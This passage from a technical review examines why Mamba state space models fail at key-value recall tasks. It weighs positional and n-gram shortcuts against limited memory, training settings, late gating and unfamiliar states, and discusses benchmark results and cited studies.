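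Mamba matched or beat every other architecture at every width. As in associative recall, Mamba's answer mostly returned at the query or the key, while for attention and Based it returned mainly at the value.

Mamba could learn Treecall even without a short convolution, which it could not do for associative recall. At width 256, it gave the right answer a probability of 93.4%, compared with 92.2% for Based, though with 320 test sequences that gap could be chance. In these models, the answer returned mainly at the value. The first layer's recurrent state carried the key to the value, and the second layer looked up the result, the same two-step solution that attention uses. The paper does not establish why this works for Treecall but not for associative recall. Treecall's much smaller vocabulary, 20 symbols instead of 8,192, may make it easier for the state to keep track of recent tokens.

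Treecall is an imperfect test of retrieval because its grammar is fixed throughout training and makes some parents more likely than others. A model can therefore learn frequent combinations and answer some queries without reading the sequence closely. Even with the key corrupted, the models gave the right answer a probability well above zero, which shows that they did learn such regularities.

Arora and colleagues kept 20% of the possible query-answer combinations out of training, then tested models on both familiar and new combinations. Attention at width 256 scored 95.62% on familiar combinations and 68.12% on new ones. The best Mamba scored 65.00%, apparently also on new combinations, although the paper's text labels this as the score on familiar ones. Mamba's scores on familiar combinations were unusually high relative to its scores on new ones. This suggests that it memorised more than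 the other architectures, but it still learned something that carries over to new combinations.

### How much this counts against the shortcut account

These results suggest that Mamba does more than take shortcuts. Its answers depend on the identity of the key, and in nine of ten models Arora and colleagues traced information about the key to the next key in the list. On Treecall, Mamba also handles keys and values at varying distances.

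A model whose answer depends on the key may still be using a positional shortcut. The positional model in the earlier toy example matched keys correctly but stored only what appeared at certain positions, and it would pass this kind of intervention on its training layout. Every associative recall sequence in Arora and colleagues' experiment has exactly 32 pairs at the start, so a model could have used such a rule there too.

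Where the tie forms is more informative. In those nine models, it forms in the first layer, where the selection gate depends only on a four-token window. Past the first few tokens, the gate therefore writes a pair the same way wherever the pair stands, so it cannot open by position at that step. The models might still fail if the list moved, because their training sequences contained no padding and they never learned to keep padding out of the state. Since every key is a single token, the experiment cannot reveal an n-gram shortcut.

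The Mamba-130M studied by You and colleagues could work differently. Its clearest weights on the pairs are in layer 22 of 24, where the activations can contain a lot of positional information. If the model stores the pairs that late, it can have a positional gate that the small models cannot. The two sets of findings would then be compatible, because the models would retrieve the answer in different layers.

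An interchange intervention on the larger model could settle this. It would involve corrupting the key in a Standard sequence, then restoring the activation at the query after each layer in turn to find the first layer at which this recovers the correct answer. If that happens after layer 5, say, the heat map of layer 22 does not show how the model finds the value. If it happens only after layer 22, the next steps would be to restore that layer's convolution output at the value and the token after it, then repeat the test on the few moved sequences that the model still answers correctly.

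## Ruling out limited memory, training settings and late gating

A Mamba model that scores 15% on a moved layout may have learned a shortcut. But its memory may be too small, its training may have gone badly, its gates may react too late, or the text may have put its recurrent state into a condition it never reached in training. A shortcut by definition works on the training layout, so the score there is the first thing to check. A model that does badly on the training layout too has some other problem, whether or not it also has a shortcut.

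### How much a fixed state can hold

The limit on memory follows from the index problem. Alice holds a string of N random bits and sends Bob a single message. Bob learns which bit he has to report only after he receives it. If the message is shorter than N bits, two different strings must produce the same message. Bob then gives the same answer for both strings at a position where they differ, so he is wrong about one of them. Allowing Bob a modest error rate lowers the required length only by a constant factor.

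In a recurrent model, Alice's string is the text before the question, the message is the recurrent state, and Bob is everything the model does after that. Recalling any of N stored bits therefore takes about N bits of state. You et al. use this argument to explain why recurrent models struggle with MQAR. They state the bound as a minimum number of state *dimensions*, which is too strict because each dimension is a number that can hold several bits.

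Jelassi, Brandfonbrener and colleagues (2024), in *Repeat After Me*, prove a similar limit for copying a random string. If the vocabulary has $D$ tokens, the string has length $L$ and the state can take $|S|$ different values, then

$$\text{error rate} \ge 1 - \frac{|S|}{D^L}.$$

Once the model has read the string, its output depends only on the state, so it can produce at most $|S|$ different copies of $D^L$ possible strings. The share of strings it can copy falls quickly once they exceed what the state can hold. A state of 100 bits can store 21 random letters. With 22 letters, the model can copy at most 9% of strings perfectly, and with 25 letters, at most about 1 in 190,000.

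MQAR is far below this limit. In Mamba-130M, each layer's state has 1,536 channels of 16 numbers, or 24,576 numbers. If there are 10,000 possible values, each takes about 13 bits, so the values of 512 pairs take roughly 6,800 bits. That is less than a third of a bit per number in one of the 24 layers, and storing the keys as well would at most double it. The lower bound therefore cannot explain a failure with 512 pairs.

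The practical limit is much lower, because a layer stores pairs on top of one another and they interfere long before the state runs out of bits. *Simple linear attention language models balance the recall-throughput tradeoff* (2024) measures this limit by training several architectures on MQAR with different state sizes. A larger state almost always raised accuracy, but architectures with the same state size differed in how well they recalled. *On the Recall Scaling Laws in Mamba* predicts the largest vocabulary and number of pairs a Mamba model can recall from the model's dimensions. The predictions closely match the paper's experiments, although the theory covers a simplified linear Mamba and treats the gates only through constants. A model that fails far below its predicted capacity probably has a problem other than limited memory.

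Jelassi and colleagues add that a model whose state has enough room may still never learn to use it. In one experiment, they trained models of about 160 million parameters to copy strings of up to 50 tokens. Mamba learned this perfectly, but its accuracy fell to zero on strings only slightly longer. In another experiment, with training strings of up to 300 tokens, the best fixed-state model learned to copy, though it needed about a hundred times as many examples as a Transformer. A Mamba of that size therefore has room for 300 tokens, and its failure just above 50 must come from what it learned.

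(They count a string as correct only if every token is right, which exaggerates the drop.)

### Accuracy as the number of pairs grows

You et al. tested Mamba on sequences of about 4,000 tokens with 1 to 512 pairs. Multiplying each accuracy by the number of pairs gives the average number of right answers per sequence.

| Pairs | Accuracy (%) | Right answers per sequence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98.50 | 1.0 |
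| 2 | 95.00 | 1.9 |
| 4 | 90.00 | 3.6 |
| 8 | 81.25 | 6.5 |
| 16 | 73.12 | 11.7 |
| 32 | 38.75 | 12.4 |
| 64 | 8.91 | 5.7 |
| 128 | 1.56 | 2.0 |
| 256 | 0.31 | 0.8 |
| 512 | 0.00 | 0.0 |

The number of correct answers, shown in the last column, falls as the list grows. If the model had room for about 12 pairs and lost the rest, its accuracy would also fall, but it would still get about 12 answers right with 64 or 512 pairs. Pairs that blur together could produce this fall, since each new pair makes all the others harder to read.

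Blurring alone doesn't easily explain the last row. Picking at random from the list of 512 values would give about one right answer per sequence. The printed scores suggest that the test used ten sequences, so chance would give about ten right answers. The model gave none, so it seems to have stopped choosing from the list.

Sequence length may be part of the reason. A companion plot gives the training length as about 500 tokens, so the test sequences were about eight times as long as those in training. Under the paper's usual rule, training sequences had at most 128 pairs, so the last two rows also have more pairs than any training sequence. If the Standard training mix went up to 128 pairs, Mamba must have recalled at least 95% of them at 512 tokens to reach its average of 99.72%. With 128 pairs at 4,000 tokens, it recalled 1.56%.

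Length alone has little effect on accuracy, since You et al. report that Mamba can still find a single pair in a text of up to 60,000 tokens. Accuracy falls when the text is long and also contains many pairs, but their experiment cannot distinguish a memory limit from a lack of training on such texts. To separate the two, one could train a model on 4,000-token sequences with up to 512 pairs. If accuracy still fell as pairs were added, limited memory would be the likely cause, and a model with a larger state should then handle more pairs before its accuracy fell.

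### What a larger state changes

You et al. also retrained Mamba-130M with two and four times the usual state size. The table shows how this affected percentage scores on the layout tests and the shared-token test, in which keys have the same last token.

| | Original state | 2 × state | 4 × state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained and tested on Shuffle | 80.98 | 88.57 | 96.92 |
| Trained on Standard, tested on Shuffle | 22.37 | 31.88 | 32.88 |
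| Trained on Standard, tested on Last | 15.44 | 40.22 | 35.89 |
| Shared last token (K2V2) | 66.01 | 78.90 | 57.11 |

The first row fits the pattern expected from limited memory. Scattered pairs are hard to store, and each increase in state size removes many of the remaining errors.

If memory also explained the drop on unfamiliar layouts, a larger state should have closed the gap between the first and second rows. Instead, the gap between training on Shuffle and training on Standard was 59 points with the original state and 64 points with the largest one. The largest model has enough memory to answer 97% of Shuffle queries, but it answers only a third of them after training on Standard. This is the paper's best evidence that a small state is not the main reason for the positional failure.

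Memory may still contribute. Doubling the state added 25 points on Last, possibly because a larger state can absorb the padding before the pairs and still keep the pairs distinct. Doubling it again lowered the score by 4 points, but this change is too small to interpret because the paper's repeated scores differ by up to 9 points.

The shared-token row is harder to explain, because the score rose by 13 points with twice the state but was 9 points below the original with four times the state. If Mamba confuses similar keys only because they overlap in memory, more memory should help. All three models scored at least 99.84% on ordinary K2V2, so they had learned their training task equally well. But they may have learned different rules, some of which use the first key token less. One run per size isn't enough to tell whether state size or chance caused any such difference.

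You et al. conclude that using the available state efficiently matters far more than enlarging it. That is reasonable for moved layouts, but the first row shows a clear benefit from a larger state. On K4V8, the version with four-token keys and eight-token values, all three state sizes stayed below 5%, so these runs don't show whether a larger state helps there.

### Training that misses the solution

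A state space model may be capable of retrieval but fail to learn it in training. Okpekpe and Orvieto investigated this with more than 3,000 training runs. Earlier researchers had concluded that recurrent models can solve MQAR only if their width is about equal to the sequence length. Okpekpe and Orvieto searched over learning rates more finely and found that two-layer Mamba models could solve it on sequences much longer than the models' width. The earlier search was too coarse to include the narrow range of learning rates at which Mamba works.

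They suspect the decay is responsible. During training, the error signal from a query passes back to the pair through the same decay factors that shrink the pair's content on the way forward. If each step keeps 99% of the state, less than 2% of the signal is left after 400 steps, so the model gets little information about what it should have stored. DeltaNet, whose update does not have to shrink old content this way, was the only recurrent design that trained about as reliably as attention.

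Poor tuning can also distort experiments that remove a component. Mamba without its short convolution failed in every synthetic setting that You and colleagues tested, but Okpekpe and Orvieto trained a single-layer Mamba without one to a score of 98%, compared with 99% for the complete model. The score was also 98% with the output gate removed. Adding a convolution to single-layer attention, however, raised its score from 2% to 99%.

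Boesch and Wee checked this in their own small models. Tuning raised Gated DeltaNet, a recurrent design, from 0.518 to 0.870 on 32 pairs without a convolution. But their Mamba-2 without a convolution stayed at or below 0.172 at all three learning rates. The two studies use different versions of Mamba and different training set-ups, so it is still unclear how much Mamba depends on its convolution for recall.

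The implementation and learning rate can also affect the score. Boesch and Wee's simplified Mamba-2 scored 0.592 on 32 pairs, while the official code with the same state size scored 0.867. Tuning the learning rate raised the official version's score to 0.955, but too high a rate lowered it to 0.606.

For the shortcut tests, this matters most when a model does poorly on the layout it was trained on. Mamba's 80.98% after training on Shuffle came from the best of five learning rates, and a finer search might raise it. The Standard-trained model scored 99.72% on the Standard layout, so its training clearly succeeded.

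But training settings can still matter when the home score is high, because two successful runs can learn different rules. You and colleagues trained one Mamba from starting weights designed to make it behave more like attention. It scored 99.96% on ordinary K2V2, almost the same as the usual model, but 80.37% on the shared-token test, where the usual model scored 66.01%. The two models had the same architecture and state size. The same starting weights left the score on Last almost unchanged, at 16.11%. The positional failure therefore looks harder to fix than the n-gram one, although both comparisons come from single runs.

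Running more learning rates around the best one, each with several seeds, tests for a training problem. If the home score rises sharply, the original failure came from training. If the home score was already high, runs should be compared by their scores on the moved or altered test.

### Four pairs among distractors

Boesch and Wee found a failure that at first looks like limited memory. They trained two-layer models of three recurrent designs on their task, which has four pairs, a run of distractors and one query. They used three sequence lengths and five seeds for each combination, and all 45 runs scored between 0.014 and 0.023, where chance is 0.019. Attention scored 1.000 every time.

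Limited memory did not cause the failure. With the same amount of state per layer, the simplified Mamba-2 could recall about 19 of 32 pairs when no distractors followed, and Gated DeltaNet with a convolution more than 31. Limited memory also makes accuracy decline gradually as pairs are added, but these models were already at chance on the shortest sequences and stayed there on longer ones.

A positional shortcut didn't cause the failure either. The four pairs always came first, so storing only the opening tokens would have helped the model by protecting the pairs from every distractor.

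Boesch and Wee attribute the failure to interference combined with sparse feedback. The model has to learn to store the pairs and ignore the distractors, but it gets feedback on only one token, at the end. By then the distractors have overwritten the pairs, so the feedback carries little information about which writes were useful.

They tested this by changing only the training. In a distance curriculum, the gap between the pairs and the query varies at random from zero to the maximum, so the model can learn the easy cases first and build on them. Evaluation always uses the maximum gap. With 64-token sequences, the curriculum raised one model's score from 0.021 to 1.000. Over ten seeds, seven runs with the curriculum solved the task (scored above 0.8). Asking more questions per sequence, without the curriculum, solved it in only one run out of ten.

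Longer sequences needed a more careful curriculum:

| Sequence length | Curriculum | Runs that solved the task |
|---|---|---|
| 256 | Random gaps up to the maximum | 0 of 9 |
| 256 | Gap grows on a fixed timetable | 4 of 5 |
| 512 | Gap grows on a fixed timetable | 0 of 6 |
| 512 | Gap grows only while accuracy stays above 0.6 | 6 of 6 |

The last row shows that the model failed at 512 tokens because the timetable moved faster than the model could learn, not because the model had reached its limit.

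The ten-seed comparison used a Gated DeltaNet that, unlike Mamba, reads the sequence in both directions. A left-to-right version solved the task in five of ten runs when training combined the curriculum with extra questions. Boesch and Wee report no curriculum results for their Mamba-2, so it is unknown whether Mamba would respond as well. At a much larger scale, they report that models converted from attention succeeded in three of three runs with 1.7 billion parameters and two of three with 8 billion.

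### When the gate learns too late what matters

MQAR puts the queries after the pairs, so the model has to store every pair that might be queried. If the question comes first, the model needs to keep only one answer. Yarden and colleagues used this order to rule out limited memory. Their prompt names a person, gives a phonebook with entries such as "John Doe: 3948874628", and then asks for that person's number. A ten-digit number takes about 33 bits, while the state in each layer of their models holds about a million values.

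They tested two pretrained Mamba-2 models. One is an 8-billion-parameter general language model from Nvidia, which they gave phonebooks of 20 to 200 entries. The other is Codestral-Mamba, a 7.3-billion-parameter code model, which they gave phonebooks of up to 500 entries because it did better. Both lost accuracy as the phonebook grew, even though the amount to remember stayed the same.

The researchers then added one word, "target", in front of the wanted entry. On long phonebooks, this more than doubled the Nvidia model's accuracy and helped Codestral-Mamba considerably. Accuracy still declined as the phonebooks got longer, but much more slowly.

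To test whether the model stored the answer in its state but couldn't read it out, Yarden and colleagues replaced the phone numbers with 20 professions and trained a linear classifier on each layer's state to identify the wanted person's profession. The classifiers succeeded more often, and from earlier layers on, when the flag was present, so the model stores the answer less well without it. With the flag, the selection gates also separated the wanted digits from other people's digits much more clearly, and in earlier layers.

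**What the gates cause.** The next experiment is an interchange intervention on the gates. It has three steps:

1. Run the model on the prompt with the flag and save the gate values at the ten digits of the wanted number.
2. Run it on the same prompt without the flag, but with those saved gate values in place.
3. Do the reverse, putting gate values from the prompt without the flag into the run with it.

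Step 2 raised accuracy almost to its level with the flag, and step 3 lowered it to its level without the flag. Although the change covers only ten tokens, it involves 71,680 gate values, because each token has one gate for each of the 128 heads (parallel parts of a layer) in each of the Nvidia model's 56 layers. Still, these gates control how strongly the model writes the number, and the experiment shows that they account for nearly all of the flag's effect.

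**Why the gates are late.** A gate can favour the wanted number only after earlier layers have added information to the token's representation that identifies its entry as the one in question. Yarden and colleagues trained classifiers to detect this information at each entry's last digit. With the flag, it appeared in the representation within one or two layers. Without the flag, detection took nearly ten layers to level off. The gates lagged behind the representation. The classifiers' success on the gates began to rise near the layer where the information first appeared in the representation, but took roughly ten layers to build up.

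To find out which layers matter, they replaced the gates in the first layer only, then in the first two, and so on. Most of the gain came from the early and middle layers. In some of these, the representation already contained the relevance signal but the gates did not yet reflect it. Replacing the entire token representation, which also changes what the layer writes and reads, gave much the same pattern as replacing the gates alone, so the gates are the most likely bottleneck.

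With the flag, a model can store whatever follows the word "target" without comparing any names, which amounts to an n-gram shortcut. High accuracy with the flag therefore shows that the model can store and return a number, but not that it can find the right one. Putting the flag on the wrong entry would show how often the model relies on the word instead of the name.

Late gating cannot explain the 15% on Last. In MQAR the model reads the pairs before it sees the question, so there is no relevance signal that could arrive late. Late gating is a serious alternative explanation when the question comes first, as in a prompt that states a task and then supplies a long document. Yarden and colleagues leave open whether the delay comes from Mamba's design or from ordinary training, which may do little to reward bringing distant information forward quickly. They tested only Mamba-2 because no large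 Mamba-3 models were available.

### States the model has never met

A recurrent model can in principle process a text of any length, yet many get worse beyond the length they were trained on. Buitrago Ruiz and Gu (2025), in *Understanding and Improving Length Generalization in Recurrent Models*, attribute this to unexplored states. Training always starts from an empty state and stops after a fixed number of tokens, so longer texts produce states that the model wasn't trained on. In a 130-million-parameter Mamba-2 trained on sequences of 2,048 tokens, for example, the spread of the numbers in the state was almost twice as large at token 8,192 as at token 2,048.

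Longer training can make this worse. One 85-million-parameter Mamba-2 handled longer texts early in training and failed only after training on more than 7.5 times the text usually recommended for its size. This fits the idea that the model gradually overfits to a limited set of states.

Buitrago Ruiz and Gu also measure how much the opening of a text affects a later prediction. They run the model on the full text and again without its first $t$ tokens, then compare the two sets of next-token probabilities:

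$$\tfrac{1}{2} \sum_x \left| q_{\text{full}}(x) - q_{\text{cut}}(x) \right| .$$

The result is 0 if the opening makes no difference and 1 if the two predictions have nothing in common. If the model assigns two words probabilities of 60% and 40% after the full text, but 90% and 10% after the shortened text, the result is 0.3. In models that failed on long texts, distant tokens at the start still had a large effect, although they should hardly matter for ordinary prose. This resembles the pattern in the Standard-trained Mamba, whose clearest weights stay at the start of the sequence.

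The remedy they recommend, state passing, starts each training sequence from the final state of a different one. With 500 extra training steps, about 0.1% of the original training, models trained on 2,000-token sequences could handle 128,000 tokens. State passing also helped on tests of finding a fact in a long text. Since the architecture and state size stay the same, the quick recovery suggests that the models failed because of unfamiliar states, not limited memory. State passing would be a good way to test whether the steep fall at 4,000 tokens in the experiment by You and colleagues has the same cause.

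Unfamiliar states and positional shortcuts are harder to tell apart on moved layouts. When Mamba is trained on Standard, its state is always empty before the first pair. In Last, the state is already full of padding when the pairs arrive. Mamba has no position signal except what its states provide, so moving the pairs to a new place is, for Mamba, the same change as processing them from a new state. Emptying the whole state just before the pairs would not separate the two explanations, because that turns the sequence back into a Standard one.

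An interchange intervention on single layers could distinguish a positional shortcut from limited memory. One would run the model on a Last sequence and empty the states of only the lower layers just before the first pair. If this restores the right answers, those layers were probably carrying a positional signal that kept later gates from storing the pairs, which is a positional shortcut. If the right answers return only when one empties the state of the layer that stores the pairs, padding had probably filled the space the pairs needed.

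### Matching the symptom to a test

| Symptom | Likely cause | Next test |
|---|---|---|
| High score on the training layout, low score when the pairs move | Positional shortcut, or padding that fills the state | Empty the state layer by layer before the first pair |
| High score on ordinary K2V2, low score when keys share their last token | N-gram shortcut, or similar keys that blur together | Let keys share their first token instead, with several seeds |
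| Score on the training layout falls steadily as pairs are added | Limited memory | Enlarge the state and see whether the fall starts later |
| Low score on the training layout, or large differences between seeds | Training settings | Try more learning rates and seeds |
| Chance-level score with few pairs and many distractors | Interference with sparse feedback | Train with gaps that grow as accuracy allows |
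| Question comes first, but accuracy falls as the text grows | Late gating | Flag the target, then swap gate values between the two prompts |
| Good score at the training length, poor score on longer texts with the same number of pairs | Unfamiliar states | Train for a few hundred more steps with state passing |

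## What the shortcuts explain about failures on unseen tasks

A Mamba model trained on one MQAR layout fails on another. In their introduction, You et al. conclude more broadly that Mamba's shortcuts cause it to do well on tasks it was trained on but struggle with unseen ones. If they are right, the shortcuts also explain how models trained on ordinary text behave.

### The steps of the argument

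| Step | In MQAR | In ordinary text |
|---|---|---|
| Training examples share a layout or template | True by design in Standard | Plausible, not measured |
| A cheaper rule than matching fits them | The moved layouts point to one | Not tested |
| Once the rule fits, little training loss remains to teach matching | Fits the scores | Doubtful |
| A new task breaks the regularity and the model fails | Shown for changed layouts | Failures shown, cause unknown |

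Ordinary text contains regularities that could teach a model an n-gram rule. *Just read twice* (Arora, Timalsina and colleagues, 2024) classifies a token as one that a language model has to predict by recall if it completes a two-token sequence that has already occurred in the same text and is rare in the training data. In the paper's example, a text mentions "Dr. Seuss" and later returns to "Dr.". A model that looks up only what followed the last token earlier in the text will get "Seuss" right unless the text also mentions another doctor. This kind of recall rewards a last-token rule, but nobody has shown how often ordinary text requires more than that.

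Training adjusts a model in proportion to its error. With the usual loss, −log p, where p is the probability the model gives the right token, the gradient on that token's score has size 1 − p. When p is already 0.99, the gradient is only 0.01, whatever rule the model used. The Standard-trained Mamba is almost perfect on the layout it was trained on, so more training on that layout would do little to move it towards matching.

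That doesn't explain why a model learns one rule rather than another, however. Pythia was just as accurate on that layout, yet its rule still worked when the pairs moved. Something else, perhaps the architecture, must determine the rule.

A shortcut would also have exceptions in ordinary text, because documents state facts at the start, in the middle and at the end. Standard MQAR has no such exceptions. Suppose a shortcut gives the right token a probability of 0.99 in 90 cases and 0.1 in ten exceptions. The gradient on the right token's logit then totals 0.9 over the 90 cases and 9 over the exceptions, so training would mostly teach the model to handle the exceptions. The shortcut could survive only if exceptions were very rare or hard to learn from. They may be hard to learn from, since Boesch and Wee's recurrent models stayed at chance on four pairs among distractors even though their loss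 remained high.

### What the cited studies found

You et al. cite several earlier papers on Mamba's trouble with unseen tasks. These papers report failures but explain them differently, and some of the failures are on familiar tasks.

In *Can Mamba Learn How to Learn?*, Park et al. (2024) trained a separate model from scratch for each task and mostly tested it on new examples of the same kind. One task was a version of MQAR with 32 key-value pairs of random vectors, which a Transformer learned easily but Mamba did not. Because Mamba was trained on this task, the result cannot show a failure to generalise to unseen tasks. Park et al. attribute Mamba's difficulty to the way it compresses the context into a small state.

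A few tests outside the training distribution gave mixed results. Models trained to fit a line through examples while ignoring outliers were then tested on clean data. Mamba did better than the Transformer when 90% of the training examples had been identical outliers, but worse when the outliers had varied.

*DeciMamba* (2024) reports that the length of the training texts severely limits how far back Mamba can effectively use its input. Unfamiliar states explain this failure on longer texts more directly than a shortcut does. *Just read twice* attributes failures to limited memory and the order in which information arrives.

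*Is Mamba Capable of In-Context Learning?* (Grazzi, Siems and colleagues, 2024) tested whether Mamba can learn a task from examples in its prompt. Mamba closely matched Transformers on simple mathematical functions and on more complex language problems. It seems to have trouble retrieving exact items from a long context rather than handling unseen tasks in general.

### Three retrieval tests on real documents

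For evidence from ordinary text, You et al. trained Mamba and Pythia on the same web text and tested them on three tasks without any training on those tasks. In FDA, the model must find a named attribute of a medical device in a document from the US Food and Drug Administration. In SWDE, it must find a named attribute on a web page, such as the director on a page about a film. In SQuAD, it must answer a question about a short passage of prose. The scores are percentages.

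| Parameters | Training tokens | Model | FDA | SWDE | SQuAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 130 million | 3 billion | Pythia | 28.22 | 20.24 | 12.23 |
| | | Mamba | 1.72 | 6.66 | 14.68 |
| 340 million | 15 billion | Pythia | 55.26 | 61.57 | 22.82 |
| | | Mamba | 8.80 | 17.37 | 25.67 |
| 790 million | 30 billion | Pythia | 62.96 | 66.14 | 28.16 |
| | | Mamba | 6.72 | 20.43 | 26.78 |

At the largest size, Mamba trails Pythia by 56 points on FDA and 46 on SWDE, but by only 1.4 on SQuAD. At the two smaller sizes, it beats Pythia on SQuAD. So whatever lowers Mamba's scores on FDA and SWDE has little effect on SQuAD's short prose passages.

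A positional shortcut could produce this pattern if Mamba learned from web text to store the opening of a document and the answers in FDA are further down. An n-gram shortcut could also produce it, since forms and web pages repeat the same labels. But at least three other causes fit the pattern, and *Just read twice* reports results on each. It used the same three tasks with different prompts and training data, so its scores can be compared with one another but not with those above.

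A recurrent model has limited memory, and a longer document gives it more to store before the question arrives. The table shows FDA scores for models with 1.3 billion parameters, each trained on 50 billion tokens.

| Document length in tokens | Transformer | Mamba |
|---|---|---|
| 512 | 85.6 | 55.4 |
| 1,024 | 83.5 | 40.1 |
| 2,000 | 79.7 | 21.0 |

The models trained on sequences of 2,048 tokens, so even the longest documents were not much longer than the training sequences. Mamba-2, which has a larger state, also scored higher than Mamba (60.8 versus 41.9) when both had 370 million parameters and 300 billion training tokens. The two designs differ in other ways, so the larger state may not account for the whole difference.

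Too little training may explain some of the failures. A 1.3-billion-parameter Mamba scored 23.3 on the FDA benchmark after 10 billion training tokens and 41.9 after 50 billion, while a Transformer scored 74.4 after 10 billion. The largest models in You et al. were trained on 30 billion tokens, so their Mamba may still have been learning something that Pythia had learned much earlier.

A model needs less memory when the question comes before the document. Arora, Timalsina and colleagues show the same effect in a task where the model reads two lists and must name the item they share. A model that reads the lists in order has to hold the whole first list in memory while it reads the second. With lists of four and 800 items, it needs to hold four items if the shorter list comes first and 800 if the longer one does. In experiments with Based, accuracy was higher when the shorter list came first,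 and the difference tended to be largest in models with a small state.

One remedy is to put the document and the question into the prompt twice. The model has then already processed the question when it reaches the second copy of the document and can use it to pick out relevant information, although Yarden and colleagues' phonebook experiments show that the gates can still react late. Repeating the prompt raised accuracy by an average of 11 points across 16 recurrent models and six tasks. On FDA, a 2.8-billion-parameter Mamba improved from 54.3 to 66.6.

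This gain doesn't prove that the failures came from memory rather than a shortcut, because repeating the prompt also moves the answer. If a fact is at token 600 of a 1,000-token prompt, its second copy is near token 1,600. A gate that opens by position might store only the second copy. The Transformer also gained, from 47.8 to 57.8 on average, so part of the benefit is unrelated to a fixed-size state.

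The three tests therefore show that Mamba retrieves poorly from some kinds of document, but they cannot show why, because You et al. did not vary where the answer appears or how the document introduces it.

### Position effects in models trained on ordinary text

Two groups varied the position of the answer when testing models trained on ordinary text. *Emergence of Primacy and Recency Effect in Mamba* tests recall with lists of short sentences such as "Mike likes Sara", followed by a query such as "Mike likes". Falcon Mamba, with 7 billion parameters, recalled the first and last sentences best and those in the middle worst. Human memory for lists shows the same two advantages, which psychologists call primacy and recency.

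Airlangga and colleagues traced the advantage of early items to a small set of channels whose state fades very slowly. Cutting the first sentence off from those channels sharply reduced recall of that sentence, while cutting it off from the same number of random channels had little effect. Part of the advantage seems to come from the empty state at the start of every text. Initially filling the state of layer 31 with random numbers improved recall in the middle of the list and flattened the recall curve.

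Placing random tokens between the list and the query lowered recall at every position. Recall fell most for the latest sentences, which reduced their advantage over earlier ones.

In the study, the dip in the middle was deeper when every sentence used the same verb than when the verbs varied. This comparison was about memory, but it also bears on the n-gram shortcut, because with a single verb all the keys ("Mike likes", "Olivier likes") end in the same token. This arrangement also lowered Mamba's score in the shared-token version of K2V2. The study attributes the deeper dip to the selection gate, but its explanation is inconsistent. It says in one place that repetition makes the model forget faster, and in another that repetition lowers Δ, which would make the model forget more slowly.

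*Beyond Semantics* (Bajaj, Mistry and colleagues, 2026) tries to separate the effect of token order from the effect of the tokens themselves. It tests four Transformers and three recurrent models: Mamba-130M, a 7-billion-parameter Falcon Mamba, and RecurrentGemma, which also has some attention layers. In the first experiment, each prompt repeats one "anchor" token several times, with random tokens in between, and ends on the anchor. The researchers record how much probability the model gives to each token that followed an earlier anchor. They average over about 5,000 prompts with new random tokens, so that no position scores higher because it holds a more common word.

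This closely resembles the test in which You and colleagues gave one key four values. The anchor is the key, and the token after each occurrence is a value. All seven models favoured those tokens over the others, so the pretrained Mambas do use the content of the text to find candidates. Which occurrence they favoured depended on the model. Mistral, a Transformer, preferred late ones and Falcon Mamba early ones, while the preference of Gemma, another Transformer, shifted with the number of repetitions. Bajaj and colleagues found no pattern that consistently separated the Transformers from the recurrent models. (The probabilities are small. With ten repetitions, Mamba-130M gave each candidate roughly 0.1% or less, so the profiles show a leaning and not what the model would usually answer.)

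The second experiment separates the architectures better. The prompt contains five three-token episodes, with 200 random tokens between them. Each episode has its own first token, then an anchor that all five share, then its own target. The prompt ends with the first two tokens of one episode, and the model has to continue with that episode's target. In MQAR terms, the first two tokens of each episode form a key, and all five keys end in the same token. The four Transformers and RecurrentGemma gave the right target the highest probability for most positions of the episode in the prompt. Mamba and Falcon Mamba were less reliable, especially when the episode was near the end.

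Errors near the end are surprising in a model whose state fades with time. If random tokens also separated the last episode from the query, they may have caused these errors by distracting the model, since Airlangga and colleagues found that such tokens hurt the latest items most.

Two studies of pretrained Mamba models found that the models have trouble with keys that share their last token, though neither was designed to test for this. As in MQAR, the cause could be either a last-token rule or a failure to keep similar keys distinct in the state.

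### A position bias is not yet a layout shortcut

A model has a position bias if its accuracy depends on where the answer appears, and a layout shortcut if that dependence comes from where answers appeared in its training data. The empty starting state, the fading of old content and limited memory can all produce a position bias without any regularity in the training data.

Retraining the same architecture on a different layout can show whether a positional preference is learned, because only a learned preference should move with the layout. Mamba's preference moved in You and colleagues' test with four values per key, and its 84-point gap on Last also came from training alone. Neither Airlangga and colleagues nor Bajaj and colleagues trained any models, so the preferences in their position profiles could be learned or not.

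An example from ordinary text in You et al. fits fading memory better than the layout shortcut that models learn from Standard, though one example proves little. In a passage from LAMBADA, a test in which the model completes the last word of a story, the answer is "Zach", a name that occurs only in the opening sentence. Mamba got it wrong, and You et al. explain that a model without global information often picks a name mentioned more recently, such as "Lexi" or "Helen". A model that had learned to store the start of a text should have done well here.

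### The same pattern in a task without keys

*The UNDO Flip-Flop* (Zhou, 2026) suggests that Mamba-style models can also learn fragile rules on tasks other than key-value recall. Zhou trained very small Mamba-2 models to track a single bit. Each sequence is a list of instructions: write a bit, ignore, undo the latest write, or read. At every read, the model has to output the current bit. Several undos in a row reverse several writes, so the model needs to remember earlier values as well as the latest one.

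In training, 80% of the instructions were "ignore" and 5% were "undo", so most undos occurred one at a time. With two layers, the model got every read right in 98.55% of sequences of up to 50 tokens, but in only 87.35% of sequences of 51 to 100 tokens. A model of the same design scored 100% on the shorter sequences and 99.05% on the longer ones when the task had no undo instruction, so length alone does not explain the drop.

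Zhou argues that the model had learned to flip the current bit at each undo instead of restoring the earlier one.

| Instructions before the read | Right answer | Answer by flipping |
|---|---|---|
| write 1, write 0, undo | 1 | 1 |
| write 1, write 1, undo | 1 | 0 |
| write 1, write 0, write 0, undo, undo | 1 | 0 |

To expose such a rule, Zhou built a pressure test with eleven writes, then ten undos in a row, then "ignore" until a final read. Accuracy fell to 41.10%, below the 50% expected from guessing, even though the sequences stayed within the training length. In 38.04% of 552 sequences that the model had answered correctly, the answer was still sensitive to a bit that an undo had discarded. Only 2.17% showed signs that the model had lost the older bits. Zhou concludes that the model fails at retrieval rather than storage.

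The pressure test is good evidence that the model had not learned to restore earlier values, but weaker evidence that it had learned to flip. Ten flips cancel out, so a flipping model would output the last bit written, while the right answer is the first. Random bits would make the two match half the time, so a flipping model should score 50%, not the observed 41.10%.

A pure flip rule also fits the training score badly. Two consecutive random bits are the same half the time, so flipping is wrong after about half of single undos. If the training lengths were spread evenly from 1 to 50, about a third of the sequences would contain an undo, and a flipping model would fail on at least roughly 8% of all sequences. The two-layer model failed on only 1.45%. Perhaps it remembered one earlier bit and swapped it with the current one at each undo. That rule handles a single undo correctly but fails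 when undos are consecutive. It also predicts 50% on the pressure test.

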